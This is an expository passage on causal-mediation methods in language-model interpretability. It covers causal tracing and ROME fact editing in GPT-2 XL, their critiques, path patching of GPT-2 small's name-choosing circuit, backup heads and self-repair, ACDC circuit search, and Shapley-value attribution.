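In the clean run, the model reads the prompt, and the researchers save every hidden state (the residual stream's vector at one token after one layer). In the corrupted run, they add noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with three times the embeddings' standard deviation, so little information about the name remains. The third run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but the researchers replace one hidden state with its saved clean value and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

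The output is the probability of the right answer, and the corrupted run is the background. A state's indirect effect is how much putting it back raises that probability. Meng and colleagues call this "restoring" a state, which corresponds to inserting in the smoke alarm example. They repeat it for ten draws of noise per prompt, so the background is a distribution instead of a single input.

They traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. The largest average indirect effects were:

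| Clean activations inserted | Token | Layer (of 0–47) | Indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | last of the subject | around 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | last of the subject | – | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | last of the prompt | around 32 | 8.0 |

(For the single hidden state, figures in the appendix imply 6.5 points instead of 8.7.)

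The new finding was the early site, at the last token of the subject's name, where MLP layers matter much more than attention. Large effects at the end of the prompt are unsurprising, because the model produces its answer there.

The results behind these averages vary a lot between facts. Inserting ten MLP outputs at the location that works best across all facts raises the probability of the right answer to 15.0%, but choosing the best location separately for each fact raises it to 23.6%. For "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token is "Windows", not the last word.

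The researchers also measured a path-specific effect by inserting a clean hidden state at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no such difference. The lowest-layer states thus seem to act through the MLPs in the middle layers.

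### From tracing to editing

Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLP layers store facts. They hypothesised that these layers take in a representation of the subject at its last token and add what the model has memorised about the subject to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact equally well.

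To test this, they tried to rewrite facts in a single layer with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that returns a value v for each key k, so that Wk = v. The edit has three steps:

1. Find the key k\* for the subject, by averaging the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token over several contexts.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output, without changing much how the model continues "[subject] is a".
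3. Change W so that it returns v\* for k\* and disturbs other memories as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

C summarises how the layer's keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by k\* cancels the fraction and leaves W_new k\* = v\*.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edit made the new false answer more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers reworded the prompt. It had little effect on answers about similar subjects, where the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before. Edits at layer 18, close to where the traces peaked, carried over best to reworded prompts. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

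### Whether a trace shows where to edit

That comparison averages over facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the trace of an individual fact predicts where an edit to *that* fact will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one at nine of the model's 28 layers. For every fact and layer, they compared two numbers:

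- The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that five clean MLP outputs around that layer recover, at whichever token recovers most.
- The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability after an edit, as a share of the largest possible rise.

Many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of editing it was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

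The researchers also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains (R²):

| Predictor | ROME, original prompt | ROME, reworded prompts | Fine-tuning five layers, noisy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 | 0.279 | 0.634 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Both | 0.948 | 0.303 | 0.666 |

The first column is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left the tracing effect almost nothing to explain. The second column doesn't have this weakness, since success on reworded prompts depends much less on the layer, but the tracing effect still adds only 2.4 percentage points. The third column is for a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit makes the model give the *true* answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. The gain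 there is only 3.2 points, and it is the largest on this score across the five editing tasks and four editing methods.

Tracing added just 0.2 points for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. So its small benefit can't be explained only by most facts being spread over many layers, where any edit hits part of them.

These results refute the assumption that a fact's own trace shows where to edit it, but not the claim that MLP layers at the subject's last token take part in recall. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) defend tracing on the same grounds. The defence is fair, but it also takes away the support Meng and colleagues had drawn from ROME's success. If edits work in layers where a fact has little tracing effect,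 a successful edit is weak evidence that the layer held the fact.

Edits can work in layers other than those causal tracing identifies because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough vector from one layer can override what others contribute. ROME searches for a vector that produces the new answer, and it needs only a layer from which that vector can reach the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more specific mechanism, in which an intervention can change the output by activating a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and links this mechanism to rank-one edits like ROME's.

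An example from Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, fits this explanation. They read out GPT-2 XL's leading candidate for the next word after each layer. For "Elon Musk was born in", "South" (for South Africa) took the lead at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" led from layer 24, so the model didn't reach the new answer in the same way as the old one. This is a single case from a demonstration of a software tool.

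Later work on editing has drawn different conclusions. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which studies a language model that isn't a transformer, accepts the finding and tests edits layer by layer. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead of layers and reports better edits than methods based on causal tracing. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing and edits the seven adjacent layers with the largest total indirect effect, but says that the weights in these layers do not store facts in isolation.

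Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing effects were largest at the last token of the subject, and edits also worked best there. Across layers, the average tracing effect correlated strongly with edit success in the model LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98) but weakly in the model Dream (0.33). Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by testing edits at different layers.

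### Noise or another name

An indirect effect also depends on what the corrupted run contains. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of noise and found similar patterns, but they didn't try using an ordinary sentence about something else as the corrupted prompt.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared corrupting the subject with noise and swapping its name for another. They wrote 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and used both methods to trace GPT-2 XL's MLP layers at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak almost disappeared with swapped names. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise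 than with swapped names.

Part of this gap may arise because the two methods measure different things. As with the prompts about Merkel and Biden, swapping names doesn't measure the effect of information the prompts share, here that both buildings are famous European landmarks. Noise removes that information too, so restoring it counts towards the effect. Neither background is wrong, but only swapping names isolates what distinguishes the two buildings.

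Noise can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small, on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". A few late attention heads normally direct 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reverses the names' roles but leaves this mechanism intact. Adding noise to the second "John" splits the heads' attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". When the researchers then restored the clean values of the earlier heads that steer these late heads, the model recovered its preference for "Mary" fully after the swap but only about halfway after the noise.

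The results also depend on which words are changed. Changing the second "John" misses most of those late heads, while changing the two names at their first mention reveals all three under almost every method.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words instead of adding noise wherever suitable words exist, though noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also advises removing only the relevant information and keeping the rest of the prompt as similar as possible. Researchers still use both methods. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) swaps subjects such as Rome and Paris, while Park and Jo used noise.

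### One layer or ten

Meng and colleagues inserted ten MLP outputs at a time because inserting just one had almost no effect. The forum post *But is it really in Rome?* notes that this procedure can't identify a single layer, although their editing method, ROME, changes only one.

Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect of a window of layers with the sum of the layers' separate effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured effects by probability, the peak joint effect was 1.40 times the peak summed effect for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that the layers may complete a computation together, or that a window blocks corrupted information that would otherwise enter between the clean layers. Either way, the layers interact, like the detectors in the AND alarm.

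Like the ratio scale in the gender-bias study, the probability scale can produce the same pattern without any interaction. If the right answer starts at 1% and each of five layers independently adds 1 to its logit, the separate effects add up to 8.4 percentage points, but the joint effect is 59 points. The scale can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a joint peak at least 20% higher whichever measure they used.

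### Probabilities or logits

The alternative to probability is the logit difference, the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's. Switching between them affects one of the three parts of the storage hypothesis, the role of the subject's *last* token. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle ones:

| Corrupted run | Probability | Logit difference |
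|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the name is corrupted with noise and effects are measured as logit differences, the middle tokens of the name have a larger total effect than the last token. These totals include the first few layers, which strongly affect GPT-2's output in any task, so they don't describe the middle layers alone. But they show that much of the last token's apparent dominance comes from the choice of scale.

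Probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct name. After the swap, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a negative effect meant −0.027 or lower. This head's effect was −0.022, so they would have missed it if they had not also measured the logit difference.

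Another advantage of the logit difference is that it is unaffected by a component that raises the scores of all names equally. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) also prefers logits, because they vary more smoothly and give more stable results when divided by the total effect. However, the logit difference requires a specific wrong answer. A prompt about the Colosseum supplies one, Rome, but a researcher who uses a noisy prompt has to choose one.

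### Carrying a fact and storing it

Even with a good background and measure, tracing a correct answer may not locate recall, because a model can answer correctly without having memorised the fact. For example, it may guess from the name alone that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea. Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 "known" facts that much of this research draws on, and found 510 that the model could probably answer by such shortcuts and 365 about subjects too obscure for it to have memorised. When they separated the cases, facts that the model had probably memorised showed the familiar effect in the middle MLP layers. For shortcuts and guesses, late MLP layers at the end of the prompt mattered most.

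The layer that causal tracing locates can also change with the wording of a fact. Benz and colleagues traced three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL and got layers 12, 16 and 20. The type of component located can differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports larger effects in early attention layers than in MLPs in two small models based on Qwen. Park and Jo also saw an early attention effect in a larger Qwen model, but the MLPs still had the main role in that model.

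A large indirect effect doesn't establish that a fact is stored where the effect is measured, as two cases show most directly. Replacing the subject's embeddings produces the total effect on its own, as in the gender-bias study, but it would do so even if later weights stored all of the model's information about the Space Needle. Replacing the last hidden state at the end of the prompt also produces the total effect, because the model's output is computed from that state. That state only passes on an answer that earlier layers have already computed.

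A large indirect effect therefore shows only that the component carries a difference between these two runs that affects this measure of the output. Finding the weights that supply the information requires further interventions, such as holding the MLPs fixed, and finding the best place to change it requires trying edits in several places.

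## Choosing the right name in GPT-2 small: effects along chosen paths

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one behaviour of GPT-2 small connection by connection to find out which later components use a given head's output. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

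The researchers generated prompts like this from 15 templates. Over 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for GPT-2 small on the same task, probably because it requires the right name to beat every other token, not just the other name.

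### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about each word to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal with the help of the previous-token heads |
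| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise the score of that name |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower the score of that name |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do much of the copying if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads pass on information about which name is repeated and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues inverted each of these signals by patching in activations from altered prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 when they inverted the name signal, to −0.99 when they inverted the position signal, and to −3.16 when they inverted both. The separate drops of 1.78 and 4.54 add up to 6.32, close to the joint drop of 6.71, so it would hardly matter which signal we inverted first.

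To measure the circuit's faithfulness, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over prompts containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit alone produced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds. The test left all the MLP layers in place, and the full model's logit difference drops to −1.1 without the MLP layers after the first. The score also compares averages over many prompts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, as Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) point out in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, so high faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit includes all the heads that matter.

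### Path patching step by step

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. At each stage they asked which earlier heads (the senders) directly influence a chosen set of later components (the receivers). The method takes four runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt with three unrelated names and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save all the activations.
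3. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from step 1 and hold every other head at its output from step 2. Let the MLP layers recompute. Save what arrives at the receivers.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only what the receivers take in, which is now the value saved in step 3. Let everything after them recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

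Step 3 freezes the other heads, so the sender's new value can reach the receivers only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. Step 4 then lets the change travel from the receivers to the output by any route. The result is a path-specific effect, with the original prompt as background and the three-name prompt as foreground. It covers every route that goes from the input to the sender, then to a receiver without passing through another head, and then to the output.

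The method finds the heads that write directly to the output (the name movers and negative name movers) when the receiver is the final residual stream. It finds the S-inhibition heads when the receiver is the name movers' queries, and duplicate-token and induction heads when the receiver is the S-inhibition heads' values.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of complete paths from input to output. In their example, a layer f₀ reads the input x, a second layer f₁ reads f₀(x) + x, and the output is the sum of everything in the stream:

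G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times in this formula, once for each path to the output. Giving each occurrence its own copy makes the paths separately adjustable:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To measure the effect of the path through both layers, we change x₃ and keep the other copies at their old value. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that this gives exactly Pearl's path-specific effect.

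These effects don't always add up to the total. Suppose f₀ copies its input, f₁ squares its input, and x goes from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 6, but changing any one copy of x raises it by only 1, so the four path-specific effects add up to 4. The missing 2 comes from the square, where two paths meet. Averaging over orders gives 2 to each path through f₁ and 1 to each of the others, for a total of 6.

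Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found the opposite problem in a real network, where the losses from separate restrictions added up to more than the loss from applying them together. They tested the standard account of induction heads, which complete a repeated sequence by finding the current token's earlier occurrence and copying what came next. On this account, a head's query, key and value each depend on only a few paths. A score of 100% means matching the original model's performance on every example, and 0% means doing no better than if all the paths through the induction heads were patched. Restricting only the value to its supposed paths gave a score of 64.1%, restricting only the query gave 48.7%, and restricting only the key gave 53.3%. These three losses add up to almost 134 points, but restricting all three together lowered the score by only 72. Adding further paths eventually raised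 the score to 73.5%.

### The recanting witness

Path patching gives the sender two values at once, a new one for the receivers and an old one for everything else. In studies of people, a variable that would need two values at once is called a recanting witness, after a witness who testifies to one thing and then takes it back.

Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, give the exact conditions. The treatment must affect the variable along a path that the chosen effect includes. The effect must also include at least one path from the variable to the outcome and leave out at least one other. They credit Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) with proving that, in most settings, researchers can't identify average natural direct and indirect effects from data when such a variable exists.

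In a medical example from *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), prenatal care may prevent premature births by preventing pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. But care may also lead a woman to stop smoking, and smoking affects both pre-eclampsia and premature birth. To measure the whole indirect effect through pre-eclampsia, we would need to know what happens when smoking has its with-care value as a cause of pre-eclampsia but its without-care value as a direct cause of premature birth, a combination we can't observe in any woman.

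Statistical adjustment doesn't solve the problem. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026) explain in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* that the analyst must adjust for the witness because it confounds the relation between mediator and outcome, but that this adjustment blocks the part of the indirect effect that runs through the witness. Both papers instead estimate the narrower effect along care → pre-eclampsia → premature birth, for which smoking needs only one value. Body mass index had the same role as smoking in the study of heavy drinking. Estimating even this narrower effect requires an untestable assumption about how a person's hypothetical outcomes are related.

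The narrower effect may also be more useful. Earlier analyses found that good prenatal care *raises* the risk of premature birth through pre-eclampsia. Bai and colleagues suggest that care leads some women to stop smoking and that withdrawal then worsens their pre-eclampsia. This harm could hide a benefit along the path that doesn't involve smoking.

In a transformer, nearly every head is a potential recanting witness, because the residual stream carries its output to all later layers. The effects along chosen paths can still be measured, because steps 3 and 4 of path patching run the model in the mixed state.

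### States that may never occur

A mixed state may be irrelevant to the model's normal behaviour even though we can run it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider a layer f₀ that cancels its input, so that f₀(x) = −x on all normal text. The next layer then always receives x + f₀(x) = 0. If x goes from 0 to 1, patching only the direct path sends that layer 1, and patching only the path through f₀ sends it −1, neither of which it receives in ordinary use. Each path can therefore have a large effect on its own, even though changing both together has none. These separate effects describe the mechanism accurately but are little help in predicting what the model will do with a real sentence.

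Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend taking all the replaced values from the same alternative prompt, which makes strange states less likely. If three components compute the same thing and a later one averages their outputs, replacing those outputs with values from three different prompts could produce an average that no real input would.

The alternative prompt should also be ordinary. When a prompt contains "The organization estimates that" followed by a number and a hyphen, GPT-2 small continues with another number 88.1% of the time. Corrupting one head's input with noise lowered this to 82.5%, while patching in a different number barely changed it, to 88.0%. But noise also removes the information that the token is a number, so the difference doesn't prove that the noisy state was abnormal.

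A more convincing check, which involves no mixed states, is to use the circuit to predict behaviour on ordinary text. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This supports the claim that the model detects duplicates, but it doesn't confirm the role of any particular head, and the researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

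### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. They repeated path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads now wrote the right name to the output. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers".

This roughly resembles the smoke alarm with OR wiring. Only four of the eight closely resemble ordinary name movers. Two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one pushes against the right answer. Part of the recovery also came from the negative name movers, which opposed the right name less, and one began to support it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) cites a later finding that partly explains this. The negative heads suppress names that earlier heads have already promoted, so there is less to suppress when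 the name movers are gone.

The backup heads also differ from a second smoke detector in being mostly inactive until the main heads fail. Their structure is closer to the rock-throwing example, in which Suzy's hit prevents Billy's. Let A be a main head, B its backup and X the information they both need, with A = X, B = X AND NOT A, and Y = A OR B. When X is 1, there are two ways to take away A's contribution:

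| Intervention | A's value as Y receives it | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove A everywhere | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A only on the connection A → Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A everywhere has no effect, because B turns on and replaces A's contribution. Removing only A's direct connection to Y has an effect of 1, because B still receives A's normal value and stays off. Ordinary patching therefore understates what A contributes in a normal run, and path patching overstates how much the model depends on A. The two results differ by the effect along A → B → Y, which has the opposite sign to the direct effect.

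### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 with outputs from other prompts made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

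Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on general text instead of one task. They define self-repair as the gap between two changes:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, but replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is about 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Self-repair occurred for many late-layer heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. This rules out a simple correction, such as assuming that later layers always make up for 70% of a loss.

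Some of the repair doesn't involve another component taking over. Before the model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, which changes the factor to a lower value S′ and so amplifies everything that remains:

Change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

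Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and the LayerNorm scale ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair. An experimenter who saw only that the logit fell less than expected could wrongly attribute the difference to a backup head.

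### What single patches miss or count twice

Heads in the same class can also be redundant. Wang and colleagues list the circuit's logit difference with a whole class removed and with all but one head of the class removed. Subtracting the first figure from the second shows how much the remaining head adds to the logit difference without the rest of its class.

| Class | Score without the class | Gain from each head alone | Sum of gains | Gain from the whole class |
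|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.60 | 1.30, 1.06, 0.45 | 2.81 | 2.02 to 2.50 |
| S-inhibition | 0.24 | 0.77, 0.68, 0.62, 0.19 | 2.26 | 2.38 to 2.86 |

(The last column gives ranges because the intact circuit's score is 3.10 according to the faithfulness test but 2.62 in the list of removals.)

The effects of the duplicate-token heads overlap, so adding their separate gains counts some of the effect twice. The S-inhibition heads overlap less or reinforce each other, and their separate gains add up to slightly less than their joint effect.

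The order of removal can even change the sign of a head's contribution. When the three name movers are removed one after another, the circuit's score falls from 2.62 to 2.26 and then to 1.91, but rises to 2.11 after the last removal. That last head, head 6 in layer 9, therefore seems to have been lowering the score, although path patching shows that it strongly supports the right name. Wang and colleagues' test for unnecessary heads uses only the absolute size of the change, so this head passed. Averaging over the orders could hide the fact that a head helps in some combinations and hurts in others.

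When effects are averaged over coalitions, a backup head's credit depends on how the heads are set. In the example with A and B, suppose that heads in the coalition work normally and the others are disabled. Either head alone produces the right answer, so each gets a Shapley value of ½, although B does nothing in a normal run. If heads in the coalition are instead given their saved activations from the clean run, A gets all the credit, because B's saved activation is 0 and inserting it changes nothing. Both calculations use the Shapley formula correctly, but the first credits B for being able to produce the answer without A, while the second counts only what each head did in the clean run.

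Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's completeness by removing the same subset of heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing their performance. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tested only a sample. The circuit and the model differed only slightly when the removed heads were a random subset or a whole class. But a greedy search for bad cases found subsets that left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the full model's original score. The published circuit therefore leaves out components that matter when certain heads are missing.

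### Automatic edge search

Finding this circuit took a lot of work by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with all the connections and works back from the output. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing the value on the edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the model's predictions are from the original ones, using the KL divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. An edge e is removed from the current graph H if

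D(full model, H without e) − D(full model, H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A removed edge keeps its corrupted value for the rest of the search, so each decision affects the later ones.

On the name task, one search took eight minutes and kept nine heads, all in Wang and colleagues' circuit. It missed the negative name movers. A much lower threshold recovered them, but the resulting graph, with 443 of the model's 32,923 edges, also included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, no threshold recovered the negative heads. A circuit scores higher on the logit difference when it favors the right answer, and these heads make the right answer less likely.

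When two edges are redundant, ACDC's result depends on which one it tests first. With the OR alarm, cutting the edge from detector A changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. Cutting the edge from B would then silence the alarm, so ACDC keeps that edge. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer built to compute OR, where ACDC removed the first input it tested and kept the other. In the lake example, the search would attribute the outcome only to the last ten fishermen tested, and not to the first 90.

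Order can affect results in trained networks too. Conmy and colleagues usually tested a layer's heads from the highest number to the lowest, but they got better results for a small model's induction heads by testing from lowest to highest. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so any difference in results between the two orders comes from the search rather than the model.

However, testing the edges into Y in a different order won't recover a backup like B in the example above. ACDC tests these edges while the edge from A to B is still intact, so B stays off and cutting B → Y never changes the output. Cutting A → Y always changes it, so the search keeps the main head and drops the backup.

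For ordinary redundancy, a researcher could repeat the search in many random orders and record how often each edge survives. Under OR, each edge would survive half the time, which equals its Shapley value. But survival rates and Shapley values don't match in general. Under AND, both edges always survive, though each has a Shapley value of ½. Each fisherman would survive in a tenth of the orders but has a Shapley value of 1/100. The survival rate measures how often an edge ends up in a pared-down circuit that still works, not how much of the output it accounts for.

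Repeating the search would also multiply the computation it takes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a faster approach that uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once, but Conmy and colleagues note that this approach is no better than the search at finding both inputs to an OR.

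## Shapley values for neurons, attention heads and edges

A search such as ACDC either keeps an edge or drops it, whereas Shapley Flow would give each edge a share of the change in output. *Shapley Flow* allows an analyst to expand the model into a graph of its internal computation. Boundary consistency keeps the credit upstream of the model the same however much of that graph the analyst draws, but credit inside the model depends on how the model computes its answer.

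Suppose two networks both double their input X, which goes from 0 to 1. The first adds two hidden units that each copy X. The second subtracts a hidden unit equal to X from one equal to 3X. The edges from X into the model get a total credit of 2 in both networks. The edges into the output get 1 and 1 in the first network, but 3 and −1 in the second. An account of the internals should include this difference, because the two networks work differently.

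A bigger problem is that the credit can also depend on how an analyst draws the same network. In a transformer, the analyst can draw the residual stream as a node after every block, or connect each component directly to every later one, as ACDC does. Take a model with two blocks and an input x that goes from 0 to 1. The first block copies its input, the second outputs 1 if its input is at least 2, and the model outputs 1 if the final stream is at least 3. Four paths lead from x to the model's output, and the output changes only when all four are on.

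| Path | Credit with the stream drawn as nodes | Credit with direct arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Through both blocks | ¼ | ⅙ |
| Through the first block only | ¼ | ⅙ |
| Through the second block only | ¼ | ⅓ |
| Past both blocks | ¼ | ⅓ |

In the first drawing, the two paths that skip the first block meet at a stream node, so depth-first search keeps them together. In the second, they leave x separately. The edge from x to the first block therefore gets ½ in the first drawing and ⅓ in the second, although both drawings represent the same calculation.

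### The number of paths

No one seems to have published an application of Shapley Flow to the inside of a transformer, and the amount of computation alone could explain why. GPT-2 small has 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks in sequence. A path can go through each block or skip it, which gives 2²⁴ paths, about 16.8 million. Counting the 12 heads of each attention block separately gives a path 13 options at each attention block and 2 at each MLP block, or 26¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths. Separating each head's query, key and value inputs raises this to about 2.7 × 10²², and distinguishing token positions would raise it further.

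Sampling the orders doesn't solve the problem, because the depth-first search still follows every path once for each sampled order. The health survey analysis sampled 10,000 orders. Sampling as many for GPT-2 small would require updating the output about 1.7 × 10¹¹ times, even with whole blocks as the units.

An analyst could save work by opening only the first few blocks and treating the rest as a black box. Opening four blocks gives only 16 paths, and by boundary consistency the credits would not change if the analyst later opened the rest. But 18 blocks come before a name mover in layer 9, so tracing credit that far takes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 paths.

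### Sampling orders of heads

Treating components instead of paths as the players of an ordinary Shapley game takes less computation. One order of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 143 new runs for each pair of prompts, besides the clean and corrupted runs. The estimate of a head's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over m random orders, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those additions divided by √m. If the standard deviation is 0.5 logits, 100 orders give a standard error of 0.05. Reducing that to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders, or about 1.4 million runs.

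Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) that the theoretical bounds on the sampling error can be quite loose. The error can be large in the lake example, where each of the 100 fishermen has a Shapley value of 1/100 but a single fisherman gets all the blame in any one order. After 100 random orders, each fisherman has a 37% chance of never having been the tenth, which would make his estimated share zero. Checking that the estimates add up to 1 can't reveal this error, because the shares add up to 1 in every order.

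KernelSHAP, a common alternative, samples coalitions instead of orders. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, give the weight of a coalition of s players out of N as

k(N, s) = (N − 1) / [ C(N, s) · s · (N − s) ]

where C(N, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. All coalitions of one head together have a weight of 1 when N is 144, and so do all coalitions of 143 heads. The coalitions of 72 heads, which are vastly more numerous, have a combined weight of only 0.028. The method thus spends many of its runs close to the two experiments that patching already uses, inserting one component and restoring one.

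### Shapley values for groups of heads

Grouping the heads makes an exact calculation possible. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads in GPT-2 small with outputs from corrupted prompts. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts from the task of choosing the right name. Replacing the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, and replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68.

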